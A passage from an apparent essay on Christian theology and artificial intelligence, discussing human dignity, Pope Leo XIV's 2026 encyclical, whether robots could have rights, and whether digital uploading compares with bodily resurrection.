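Bjork accepts that this account will not reassure secular humanists who base human worth on human nature alone. The account also creates a difficulty for believers, because nobody can observe whom God values. Someone who wants to exclude a group can deny that God has any purpose for its members, and examining them will not disprove the claim. Reason, speech and the capacity to suffer are imperfect signs of worth, since some human beings lack one or more of them, but victims and their defenders can at least point to them.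 Bjork's account explains why people have worth better than it helps anyone prove that worth to an oppressor.

Catholic teaching offers a more visible sign, which is simply being human. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he writes that a person's dignity comes from existing and does not depend on abilities, wealth, position or even right and wrong choices.

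This protects Herzfeld's friend and a newborn baby alike, because anyone can see that they are human. A machine person would be a harder case, since it would exist too. The pope comes closer to addressing it in a sentence quoted in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), published by the American Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB). He says that human beings always transcend "any possible technical simulation" because they are called to a full life of relationship and self-giving. Catholics can conclude from this that no simulation of a human being amounts to the human being, but it doesn't address a machine that simulated nobody and was a person in its own right.

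Williams disagrees with the theologian Robert Song, who thinks Christians can give up the idea that humans are unique and should worry instead about naturalism, the belief that people are nothing but matter. Williams argues that because Genesis describes only human beings as made in God's image, their dignity must include something that only they have. He infers that Christians have their own reasons to deny robots anything resembling human rights. It would still not be acceptable to mistreat robots. Many Christians oppose cruelty to animals without thinking animals are in God's image, and if a machine could suffer, they could oppose cruelty to it for the same reason.

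### Life after death

Christians have traditionally hoped that God will raise the dead bodily, while some writers on technology hope to survive as information. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect people to upload their personalities into computers and keep backups, which would save them from accidents, disease and old age. Bjork thinks this means trusting something people have made to do what only God can do. He also considers it a mercy that God keeps fallen humanity away from the tree of life in Genesis 3, because endless life in that condition would be hell.

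The physicist Frank Tipler goes much further. As Edwards describes Tipler's theory, everyone who has lived in any possible universe will live again in digital form at the "Omega Point", a culmination of cosmic history that Tipler identifies with God. Many modern theologians would object that human life needs a body like the one we have now, with its appetites and griefs.

Edwards finds that the Church Fathers, the leading Christian writers of the early centuries, valued these things less. Evagrius taught monks to free themselves from passion so that they could love without hindrance. Origen thought the soul kept the body's form after death but not its flesh. Gregory of Nyssa blamed humanity's animal nature for the fall, and Augustine expected the saved to be incapable of sin. Edwards adds that people whose bodies could not decay would have no reason to feel hunger or thirst. Anyone who rejects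 digital survival because it would end appetite and pain would therefore have to reject much of what these writers hoped for.

The Fathers still thought bodies important, and Edwards argues that they believed in the body's future immortality more literally than their modern critics do. They worried about corpses lost at sea, eaten by animals or long since decayed, and Gregory suggested that the soul stays attached to the scattered particles and will rebuild the body from them. They would have agreed with Tipler that people should keep the memory of their own past. But Edwards is sure that digital immortality would not have satisfied them without a creation out of nothing, a fall, and redemption through Christ. Many would have added that Christ died in vain if everyone returns to life and is saved regardless.

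Williams also warns against treating flesh and blood as essential to being human, since Paul expected the dead to rise with spiritual bodies that had neither. He distinguishes resurrection from AI by saying that a risen body succeeds an earthly one, whereas AI does not. This is true of a robot built from scratch, but a defender of uploading could answer that a digital copy does succeed an earthly body, because engineers would make it from a person's brain. However, they could make two copies from the same brain. Both would remember the same childhood, but they could not both be the person who had it. Gregory's theory largely avoids this problem, because it holds that each soul rebuilds only one body.

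Puddefoot's requirement that a humanlike being must face death does not favour resurrection over uploading, since the risen do not die again and an upload with good backups might not die either. Both could count as human if having lived a mortal life is enough, but neither could if a person has to remain mortal. Under the same requirement, the makers of a humanlike robot could not keep a backup of it, so any hope it had of living again would have to rest on a promise from God.
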